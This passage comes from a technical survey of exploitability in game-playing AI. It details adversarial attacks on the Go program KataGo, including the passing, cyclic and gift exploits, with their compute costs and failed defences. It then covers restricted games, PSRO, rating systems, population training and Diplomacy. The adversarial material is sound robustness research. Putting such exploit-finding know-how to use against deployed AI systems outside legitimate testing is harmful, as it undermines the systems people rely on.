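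Several runs are better than one, because training can miss a weakness by chance. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of finding a particular exploit. Five independent runs will all miss it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and it takes 14 runs to bring this below 5%. The best exploiter gives the strongest bound, and averaging its winnings with those of failed runs would weaken it. But the highest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. With three equally good exploiters, it will exceed their true winnings by about 0.85 standard errors on average. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best exploiter first and then measuring its winnings in new games.

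A learning curve shows how the exploiter's winnings changed during training. If they were still rising at the end, more training would probably have raised the bound. A curve that levels off well above zero is more informative than one that stays at zero, although neither proves that the exploiter has found a best response.

Finally, the evaluator should run the same exploiter on strategies whose exploitability is known exactly, and report how much of it the exploiter finds. For the exploiters in *NashPG*, abrupt dark hex would be a useful test, since its exploitability can be calculated exactly. The test strategies should be about as strong as the system under evaluation, because a random player is easy to beat, and as a strategy approaches equilibrium, even a small absolute shortfall becomes a large share of the total exploitability. In games too large for exact calculation, a second exploiter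 of a different kind can at least reveal a large shortfall, as local best response did for Slumbot.

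## The cost of finding an exploit: evidence from Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program plays it perfectly. As in chess, exploitability therefore barely distinguishes between programs. A more useful measure is the search cost, the amount of computation an attacker needs to find a winning strategy.

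### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, propose three definitions of robustness, and two of them concern computation.

A system is human-robust if it doesn't make mistakes that a person would have avoided. In a hypothetical test, an all-knowing observer picks the moments when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the system, so that the person doesn't have to predict when it will go wrong. The system fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. This definition leaves out how hard the mistake was to provoke. It also ignores mistakes that no human would notice, so a system that works on problems beyond human ability could pass and still have serious weaknesses.

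Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the system it plays against. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments can only give an upper bound. If one attack succeeded after 2,000 days of processor time, another may need less. A trained exploiter's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. Both bounds can make a system look safer than it is.

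Researchers often divide the computation used to find an attack by the computation used to train the system. If the attacker only has to win half its games, this ratio can't exceed 1, because the attacker could repeat the system's own training and get an equal opponent. An attacker who can copy the system's weights gets an equal opponent without any training, so the ratio is only useful when the attacker can't copy them.

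Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a system's results against an adversary improve as it uses more compute at inference. In Go, researchers measure this compute in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before choosing a move. They compare the rate of improvement with how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself that has a fixed number of visits. A program can improve quickly and still lose to the adversary at every number of visits that is practical to run.

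### Training an adversary against KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against KataGo's strongest network from June 2022. They had grey-box access, meaning they could run the network but not see its weights. The network stayed fixed, and each adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

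The adversary learned in much the same way as KataGo, but it played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. These predictions did not account for KataGo's own lookahead. Simulating that would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

The adversary started from random play, as did the chess exploiter that never learned to win. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary first against older, weaker versions of KataGo, and moved to a newer version whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the newest network, they increased the number of visits KataGo used per move. The adversary could also learn from games it lost, because its network had to predict more than the winner, such as who would own each point on the board.

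Wang and colleagues report how much compute each attack took alongside its win rate, because a similar program trained for longer could also beat KataGo. They also give evidence that the adversaries found a specific weakness and aren't simply better players. The wins form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats human professionals and the adversaries beat KataGo, but the adversaries lose to human amateurs.

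### The passing exploit and the scoring rules

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo with look-ahead switched off. At this setting, KataGo plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary used 600 visits of look-ahead per move while KataGo used none, so the attack doesn't strictly meet the condition on computation per move in Tseng and colleagues' definition.

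The adversary secures one corner and scatters a few stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes, as if it had already won. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo gets no points for empty areas that the adversary's stones also touch, so the adversary wins.

As in the earlier AlphaZero exploit, the win depends on dead stones that human players would have removed before counting. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo was following human custom when it passed. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all the options that make KataGo play more like a human. KataGo had also trained under many sets of rules, with the current rules as part of its input, and the set they used was at least as common in training as any other. So KataGo lost by the rules it was supposed to be playing. Still, the exploit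 would matter little to someone who only plays by human rules.

The passing exploit was also easy to stop. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used just 8 visits, although a version of the adversary that used more compute to simulate KataGo's look-ahead won 88%. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against KataGo with this rule, which was only slightly weaker than the original in ordinary play.

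### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the protected version. This adversary found an exploit that doesn't depend on the scoring rules. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, and meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as a human amateur would. But KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

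This adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against the unprotected version it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, KataGo still lost 72% of games. That figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%. Even at the low end of that range, more thinking time was clearly not a practical defence, and a move at this setting takes over an hour on an expensive home computer.

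The cyclic adversary needed 2,223 GPU-days of training, over 100 times as many as the passing adversary. But the search only has to be done once. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

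Other Go programs also had this weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These rates are low partly because the adversary still chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. Human players can adapt the strategy to a new opponent, and have used it to beat both programs as well as FineArt and Sai. Training-compute robustness doesn't account for this kind of reuse.

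### Hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more such positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the newest network at 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the same adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the hardened networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues continued in the same way against later networks. This table shows the cyclic attacks on successive versions of KataGo. The cost includes all the training that went into an adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from:

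| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more visits | Cost in GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 3,378 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 | 9% |

These results show that the defence had not removed the weakness after almost a year and a half. A retrained adversary still beat the May 2024 network, even though Wu had added positions from the two adversaries that beat the December 2023 one. The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that the defence was making KataGo weaker, since each row involves a different adversary with different training.

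One of those two adversaries found an exploit that doesn't involve a ring. Tseng and colleagues call it the gift attack, because KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which that network becomes superhuman. It worked much less well when KataGo had more visits, so KataGo was fairly robust to it by the third definition, but not by the first, since a human would have kept the two stones.

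### Reading the compute ratio

The compute used to attack KataGo rose by 65% between 2022 and 2024, from 2,223 to 3,671 GPU-days, and the 2024 adversary won less often. The ratio of attack compute to training compute, in the last column of the table, still fell from 10% to 9% because KataGo's own training nearly doubled, from 21,681 to 41,511 GPU-days. Only a tiny part of that extra training was aimed at cyclic attacks. A developer can therefore lower the ratio just by doing more ordinary training, even if attacks require no less compute.

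The attacker's starting point matters even more. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network started from one that had already taken 3,378 GPU-days to train, so adapting it took only 293 more. That is 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo, compared with 9% for an attacker who starts from nothing. After a first successful attack, the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much compute the next one will need.

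The ratio also depends on how researchers estimate the compute used to train the defender. Wang and colleagues estimate that the original cyclic attack used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, while Tseng and colleagues estimate 10% for the same attack on the same network. Both report 2,223 GPU-days for the attack, so the difference comes entirely from their estimates of KataGo's training.

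### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that people have already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to cover more attacks by automating the process. They first trained the June 2022 network against the original cyclic adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final network dates from January 2024.

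Defending against a known adversary took little time or computation. Within each round, the network soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. The attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side.

But the final network still lost to adversaries that had trained against it. The ninth adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had never played the networks from the intermediate rounds. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings, but it still found a cyclic attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits. After 500 GPU-days, it was already winning more than 60% at 256 visits, so it broke the hardened network sooner than the original adversary broke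 the undefended one.

Training the new adversary took 1,401 GPU-days in total. That is 5% of the compute used to train the final network, counting the original KataGo training, and 21% of the 6,615 GPU-days that the nine rounds added.

The hardening did help when the network had more visits. At 4,096 visits, the new adversary won only 4% of games and didn't improve with further training, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended network at that level. Another new adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but also failed when the network had many more. Testing only these two would have made the network look nearly secure at 4,096 visits, where the ninth adversary won most of its games.

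The earlier rounds could have been misleading in the same way. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the networks they had trained against, which made those networks look robust. The ninth adversary later beat all of those networks, even when they used many visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

The hardened network also became weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games against the June 2022 network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits.

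### Changing the network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, in which every layer can relate any two points on the board. The program trained by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

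The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78%, even though the program now had 65,536 visits. The whole attack took 467% as much compute as training the program. That percentage is high because the program had very little training, so it isn't evidence that the transformer is far more robust than KataGo. Retraining the adversary took only about 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 it would take to train an equal program from scratch.

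Combining the two types of network also looks promising against a fixed adversary. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a convolutional network with one that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. Each played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost about 70% of its games and the mixed network about 24%.

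They did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, so 24% may greatly understate its weakness. Tseng and colleagues' transformer did even better against the original adversary, though those games started from an empty board. It then lost most of its games to a retrained adversary.

The KataGo project released transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This evidence is about ordinary positions, so we can't infer from it what a newly trained adversary could do.

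### Is self-play the cause?

Since convolutional networks are not the only cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. A program whose only opponent is equally strong and plays the same way may have little reason to explore unusual positions. If both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither will learn to exploit the other's mistake. All the programs known to be vulnerable probably learned through self-play, but they have much else in common, so this is fairly weak evidence that self-play is the cause.

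The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues tested is evidence that self-play isn't necessary to cause the weakness. It learned from a million games between strong human players and never played against itself, yet it lost most of its games from positions with rings. But the network was fairly small, so it may have lost partly because it was weak in general. The mixed network learned from the same games and did much better, so the choice of network clearly matters too, at least against a fixed adversary.

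In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, Wu offers an explanation that would also apply to human games. A group of stones is safe if it encloses two "eyes", empty spaces that the opponent cannot fill. Players often judge whether an eye is real by checking the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false. In a group that loops back on itself, eyes that look false by this rule can be real. Such groups are rare in ordinary games, so training on those games does little to correct a network that has learned something like the usual rule.

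Rarity does not seem to be the whole problem. Wu says that, with added examples, KataGo now correctly judges most of the positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, the number and type of their eyes, and the fights around them, and no training set covers all the combinations. The networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation, whereas people usually understand the idea after a few. This suggests that the way neural networks generalise is part of the cause, regardless of which games they learn from.

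A fairer test of self-play would compare programs with the same type of network, the same amount of training and about the same strength in ordinary games. One would learn by self-play and another by playing a varied population of opponents. Researchers would then train several new adversaries against each program, using equal compute and testing several visit levels. If beating the program trained on the varied population took much more compute, self-play would be at least part of the cause of the weakness. Researchers would also need to count how often rings occurred in each program's training games, because a varied population might help only by producing more of them. They could check this by adding enough rings to the self-play games to match and repeating the attacks.

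## Measuring robustness against a finite collection of strategies

Evaluators can define a game over a collection of programs, such as the entrants in a competition or versions of a network saved at different stages of training. Each player picks one program, the programs play each other, and each player receives their program's average payoff. Game theorists call this a restricted game, because players may use only the strategies in the collection. It is often small enough to solve exactly, even when the full game is far too large.

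### Building a game from simulations

*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys how analysts build and use such games. They gather some strategies, simulate the combinations many times and enter the average payoffs in a table. They then use the table to find an equilibrium and calculate each player's regret, which here means how much the player could gain by switching to another strategy.

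In one of their examples, three bidders compete for three goods in successive auctions. Each bidder offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next good would add to the value of its winnings so far. After 10,000 simulations of each combination of strategies, the only equilibrium is for everyone to offer 30%. Each bidder then earns 51.5 on average, and one that switched alone would earn 44.2 by offering 50% or 28.9 by offering 70%. Switching to 40% would also earn less, about 50.5. But the table can't show whether a bidder would gain by offering 25%, or by taking the later auctions into account, because neither strategy is in the collection.

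The number of strategy combinations grows quickly. Five players with ten strategies each have 100,000 possible combinations, or 2,002 if the players are interchangeable. Checking a proposed equilibrium takes much less work than simulating every combination, because the analyst only needs to know what happens when one player switches strategy and the others don't. If each of the five players uses a single strategy in the proposed equilibrium, there are 45 such switches to simulate.

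### What the table leaves out

Suppose a collection of rock-paper-scissors strategies contains only "always rock" and "always paper". Paper beats rock, so both players choose paper in the restricted game. Neither has any regret, since switching to rock would turn a draw into a loss. In the full game, "always paper" loses every round to scissors, so its exploitability is 1.

Regret within a collection is therefore only a lower bound on regret in the full game. Let X be the collection, S the full strategy set and y the opponent's fixed strategy. Then

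max over x in X of u(x, y) ≤ max over x in S of u(x, y)

Adding strategies to X can raise the left side but never lower it. The value of the restricted game isn't a bound on the full game's value in either direction, because both players lack some of their strategies. It is too high for a player if the opponent's missing strategies matter more than the player's own, and too low if they matter less.

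### Adding best responses in rounds

Double oracle, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003 for two-player zero-sum games, uses each restricted game to decide which strategies to add next. It solves the restricted game, finds each player's best response in the full game to the other's equilibrium strategy, adds these responses to the collection and starts again. It stops when neither player can gain from a best response. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, it goes through three rounds:

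| Known strategies | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response in the full game | Gain for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any | 0 |

If the best responses are exact and the number of pure strategies is finite, double oracle eventually ends, because every round before the last adds a new strategy. When it ends, no strategy in the full game offers any player a gain, so the final mixture is an equilibrium of the full game. In each round, the players' gains from best responding sum to the exact NashConv of the current mixture.

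The process may have to add every strategy before it ends, as it does here. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) gives rock-paper-scissors as an example of this worst case, but cites evidence that equilibria in many games need relatively few strategies. Needing only a few matters a great deal in a game like Leduc hold'em, which has too many pure strategies to add them all.

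Adding strategies does not always lower the regret of the restricted equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues describe a four-strategy game in which adding the strategies in numerical order raises this regret from 3 to 4 and then to 5, before it drops to 0. Double oracle would finish this game much sooner, because strategy 4 is the best response to both strategy 1 and itself. In rock-paper-scissors, however, double oracle's second round does not reduce regret.

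One way to avoid setbacks is to choose the mixture of known strategies with the lowest regret in the full game. That regret can't rise when the collection grows, since the old mixture is still available. But finding the mixture requires many best-response calculations, and Wellman and colleagues report that this method does not always find useful new strategies faster than other methods.

### Learned best responses

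When a game is too large to compute exact best responses, researchers can train a network to approximate them. Lanctot and colleagues call this method policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It starts with a policy that plays at random. In each round, a new network trains against opponents drawn from a mixture of the existing policies. PSRO then adds the network to the collection, simulates games between it and the other policies to fill in the payoff table, and calculates a new mixture.

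Each new network learns to beat a mixture of earlier policies, and different rules for choosing that mixture give different methods. Using the restricted game's equilibrium gives an approximate version of double oracle. Weighting all earlier policies equally gives fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour. Using only the latest policy gives a simple form of self-play.

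Lanctot and colleagues argue against training only on the equilibrium mixture, because the network then gets no training in situations that the mixture never leads to. Their own rules give every policy in the collection a minimum probability.

Double oracle's guarantee no longer holds when the responses are learned. If a round of PSRO finds no improvement, either none exists or the network failed to learn one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that never discovered scissors would stop after the second round with "always paper" as the solution. The gain a network achieves is still a valid lower bound on the largest possible gain, as it is for any trained exploiter.

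Lanctot and colleagues measured the exact NashConv of PSRO's mixtures in Leduc hold'em and found that it fell quickly at first, then levelled off above zero. Neural fictitious self-play, which trains a network to imitate the average of its own past play, improved more slowly at first but ended up less exploitable. But PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents.

They think PSRO levelled off partly because it draws one complete policy at the start of a hand, while the other method learns separate probabilities for decisions deep in the game. A mixture of complete policies can in principle achieve the same results, but may need far more policies than PSRO trains.

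### Sampling error and missing strategies

A payoff table can be wrong because the analyst simulated too few games, and statistics can put a limit on this kind of error. Let c be the range of possible payoffs, N the number of payoffs to estimate and ε the error allowed in each. Wellman and colleagues give a number of games per entry that keeps every estimate within ε of the truth, except with probability δ:

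m = c² × ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose ten programs play a symmetric zero-sum game in which a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. There are 45 pairings, so N = 45 and c = 2. With ε and δ both at 0.05, each pairing needs about 6,000 games, or 270,000 in total. An equilibrium of the estimated table then has a regret of at most 2ε, or 0.1, against the other programs in the collection.

Such guarantees are conservative. In a small auction game with only 20 simulations per entry, Wellman and colleagues calculated that the estimates could be off by about 5.6. They then resampled the recorded results 50 times, rebuilt the table each time, and calculated the regret of the original equilibrium in each version. The regret averaged 0.24, with a 95% limit of 0.72, while the true regret was 0.01.

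None of these calculations accounts for strategies missing from the table. After a million games between rock and paper, the estimated payoffs would be almost exact, but the estimated regret of "always paper" would still be too low by 1. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects solutions of a restricted game with those of the full game, except in the limit, and that analysts mostly have to rely on experiments. A narrow confidence interval around a small regret can therefore mislead readers who take it to cover all opponents.

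### Rating the members of a population

People usually want a ranking rather than a table of payoffs. The Elo system, which chess federations use, gives each player a number R and predicts results from the difference between two numbers:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each game, A's rating changes by k × (result − predicted probability), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and k sets the step size. A single number per player can't represent a cycle. If "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" play each other equally often, they all get the same rating, which predicts even matches although the winner of each is certain.

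Adding a copy of one program makes the ratings worse. Suppose the population contains two copies of "always rock", which draw with each other, and every pair plays equally often. Paper now beats two opponents, and scissors loses to two. As a result, paper is rated 92 points above rock and 183 points above scissors. By the Elo formula, paper should beat scissors 74% of the time, but it always loses.

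Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead scores each program by its average payoff against an equilibrium of the payoff table. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly. The two copies of rock then split the one-third probability that a single copy would have had, and every program still scores 0. Duplicating a program therefore doesn't change any program's score under Nash averaging.

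α-Rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, borrows a model from evolutionary biology. It imagines a population in which everyone uses the same program. From time to time another program appears, and the better it does against the current one, the more likely it is to take over. A program's score is the share of time for which it dominates in the long run, and the parameter α sets how strongly success affects a takeover.

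With one copy of each program, the three programs in the cycle get a third each. With a second copy of rock, the scores change. Assume that every other program is equally likely to appear, and that a winning program always takes over while a losing one never does. Scissors then gives way twice as fast as paper does, because either copy of rock can replace it. The results for the population with two copies of rock are:

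| Program | Elo, relative to rock | Nash averaging | α-Rank | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (each copy) | 0 | 0 | 20% | 1 |
| Paper | +92 | 0 | 40% | 1 |
| Scissors | −92 | 0 | 20% | 1 |

Each of these programs loses every round to its best response, whatever its rating. If we remove the extra rock and add a program that chooses all three moves with equal probability, the new program gets the same rating as the others under all three systems, although its exploitability is 0. The ratings depend only on average results within the population, so they don't measure how a program does against opponents outside it, and they can hide the fact that a program always loses to an opponent inside it.

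Ratings can still be useful for choosing which programs to study. In an example from Wellman and colleagues, α-Rank compared 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different points in training. Late versions got most of the top scores, but one saved 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones.

Czarnecki and colleagues found that in many popular games, cycles become less common as strategies approach an equilibrium. Ratings might therefore be safer for very strong programs, but KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack are a reason not to rely on this.

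### Do populations make agents harder to exploit?

Agents that learn together can become too dependent on each other's habits. Lanctot and colleagues tested this in a grid-based laser tag game, where players score by hitting each other with a beam. They trained pairs of agents in several identical runs, then swapped partners between runs. The pairs' combined scores fell by 34% on a small map and by 72% on a larger one. With a parallel version of PSRO, the losses were only 5.5% and 15%. The swapped partners had not trained to exploit anyone, so the smaller losses are evidence of better generalisation to unfamiliar partners, not of worst-case robustness.

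In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether training an agent against a population of opponents makes it more robust to new attackers, using a zero-sum version of laser tag. They trained one agent against up to 80 opponents that learned alongside it and differed only in their random starting weights. After 25 million steps, they froze the agent and trained new attackers against it. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform agents trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outperform agents trained against 80 opponents.

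All 80 opponents in this defence trained for as long as the agent did, so the defence used 81 times as many steps as training the agent alone. The attack then needed almost twice as many steps as before, relative to the agent's own 25 million, but this was still only about 1.5% of the steps used in the whole defence.

The result also depends on when the attack stops. Attackers trained for up to 50 million steps kept improving against the population-trained agents and eventually beat them on average. Against the self-play agents, the attackers' average results got worse after 20 million steps. An evaluator who looked only at the end of training would conclude that self-play had produced the more robust agents. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training against the self-play agents was less stable. Keeping each attacker's best version, rather than its last, would give a tighter bound.

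Training against two opponents was enough in the researchers' other game, Simple Push. One player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. The original attack failed until the researchers added a channel through which players could send each other meaningless signals. An agent trained against two opponents then did about as well under attack as a self-play agent did against its normal partner, and training against 16 brought no clear benefit over two. The researchers think Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, whereas laser tag allows more variation.

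League training gives the agents in a population different roles. DeepMind used it for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Main agents are trained to play well against all members of the population, main exploiters to find weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters to find weaknesses in the whole population. The league keeps old versions of agents so that current ones don't lose the ability to beat them.

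Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares league training with other methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II, in experiments first published in *FightLadder* (2024). The agents saw only the screen, and both sides played the same character. For each method, the researchers froze the agents with the highest Elo ratings and trained new exploiters against them until the results stopped improving. Each cell gives the figure for the agent on the left of the screen, then for the one on the right:

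| Training method | Steps, in millions | Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning at two speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The exploiters beat the agents trained with every method. Ding concludes that league training and PSRO can make agents more robust, because exploiters won 99% of games against a policy trained only on the game's built-in opponent. But the two independent learning methods, which use no population, did about as well as the league. The differences are only a few percentage points, and the win rates for a single method varied by up to five points over three runs. With win rates this high, counting the steps each exploiter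 needed, as Czempin and Gleave did, would compare the methods better.

The left-hand league agent trained for 14 times as many steps as the left-hand independent learner and was rated 600 points higher, which corresponds to a 97% chance of winning. But its exploiter won 94% of games, compared with 96% for the independent learner's exploiter. At one stage of league training, the left-hand main agent was beating all the right-hand agents except the current main one, so it would have looked quite robust within the league. People also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as crouching in defence and kicking low at the right moment.

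### Searching for different kinds of opponent

Opponents that differ only in their starting weights may all learn much the same strategy. Quality diversity algorithms are designed to avoid this by keeping many good solutions that behave differently. MAP-Elites, one of the best known, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found for each. It repeatedly alters a stored solution and tests the new version, which goes into the cell matching its behaviour if it performs better than the solution already there.

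*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, which applies this idea to simulated football. MADRID tests TiZero, a trained football agent, from many starting positions. It groups these positions into 160 cells by the ball's location on the pitch, with a separate set of cells for each of several reference policies. In each cell, it searches for the position with the highest estimated regret, which is roughly how much better the reference policy does there than TiZero. One of the failures it found involves the offside rule.

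With MADRID, developers can see a range of weaknesses, whereas a single exploiter might repeat one successful trick. The regret is only a lower bound, because a policy better than the reference policies might expose a larger mistake. MADRID also starts play directly from the positions it finds, which a real opponent might not be able to reach.

Searching for opponents is harder, because how good or unusual a strategy looks depends on whom it plays. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that improves each side of a game in turn by searching for new strategies against a fixed selection of the other side's. In a game of cat and mouse, for example, it looks for many ways to catch the current mice, and then for many ways to escape a selection of the resulting cats.

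The original version made this selection based on how the strategies behaved. One of the new versions first plays every candidate against all the fixed opponents from the previous round, then ranks those opponents by how well they did against it. Two cats that produce the same ranking probably pose a similar challenge, even if they move differently. A cat that easily catches fast mice but misses those that hide poses a different challenge from one with the opposite record. The algorithm groups candidates with similar rankings and keeps the best from each group.

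Anne and colleagues report that using tournament results produced better and more varied strategies than the original method in Pong, a cat-and-mouse game, and a chase between teams. They measured quality and diversity in a further tournament among the strategies that the competing versions of the method had found, so opponents that no version found could not affect the scores.

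## Opponents with aims of their own

Outside two-player zero-sum games, opponents' aims usually conflict with the system's in some ways and agree with them in others. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving vehicle approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The vehicle can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. If the family waits, the vehicle gets its highest payoff by maintaining its speed and a lower one by slowing down. If it stops, its payoff is zero whatever the family does. If the vehicle maintains its speed and the family crosses, the vehicle loses 50 and the family loses 100. Both lose much less in a collision at low speed.

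### What an equilibrium no longer guarantees

In one equilibrium of this game, the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits. In another, the vehicle stops and the family crosses. There is also a mixed equilibrium. Each side prefers the equilibrium in which it goes ahead, so payoffs differ between equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff.

Players in a two-player zero-sum game can also combine strategies from different equilibria without harm, but the players in this game can't, and neither could the couple who wanted to see a film together. If each side plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, the vehicle hits the family at full speed.

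The game value therefore no longer works as a reference point for exploitability. An evaluator could compare the vehicle with its security strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff, but that strategy is to stop every time. The family's security strategy is to wait. A vehicle that always stops would get a perfect score on this measure, even if the family also played safe and neither ever moved.

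The worst-case opponent is also less plausible here than in a zero-sum game, where hurting the system always helps the opponent. If the vehicle maintains its speed, the family can do it the most damage by stepping in front of it, but the family then loses twice as much as the vehicle. Few people would do this on purpose, though the evaluator can't ignore it because some do it by accident.

With more than two players, opponents can also work together. In three-player heads and tails, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. If all three choose at random, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two can gain at the third's expense by both switching to always playing heads. The third can stop this by playing heads too, although if the other two secretly toss a coin before each round and both play the result, the third loses 1 per round on average whatever it does. Each of the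 two still plays heads half the time, so neither looks unusual alone.

### Seven players in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. All players reveal their orders at once. A unit can support another player's unit, and winning without such help is very hard. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages, so they can cooperate only through their moves. Under the scoring rule that most of the following tests use, the seven scores add up to 100%, and an equal share is 14.3%. The game is zero-sum as a whole, but two players can gain together at the expense of the other five.

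Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained a network called the blueprint to imitate moves from 46,148 human games. Their program SearchBot improves on the blueprint during play by computing an approximate equilibrium for each turn, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint afterwards. SearchBot achieved an average score of 26.6% in anonymous games on a popular website and ranked 17th of 901 players.

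Copies of SearchBot that compute their strategies separately could settle on incompatible equilibria, like the vehicle and the family. Gray and colleagues checked for this by averaging the strategies from two independent calculations. In the simplified game that SearchBot solves each turn, the average was about as close to equilibrium as the separate strategies.

To estimate exploitability in the full game, they gave six seats to copies of one program and trained a network in the seventh. SearchBot needed at least a minute per move, which was too slow for training, so they trained a faster clone to imitate it. They also invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses, and tested a simple program called BRBot, which looks one turn ahead for the best reply to the blueprint. The table gives the average score of the single player:

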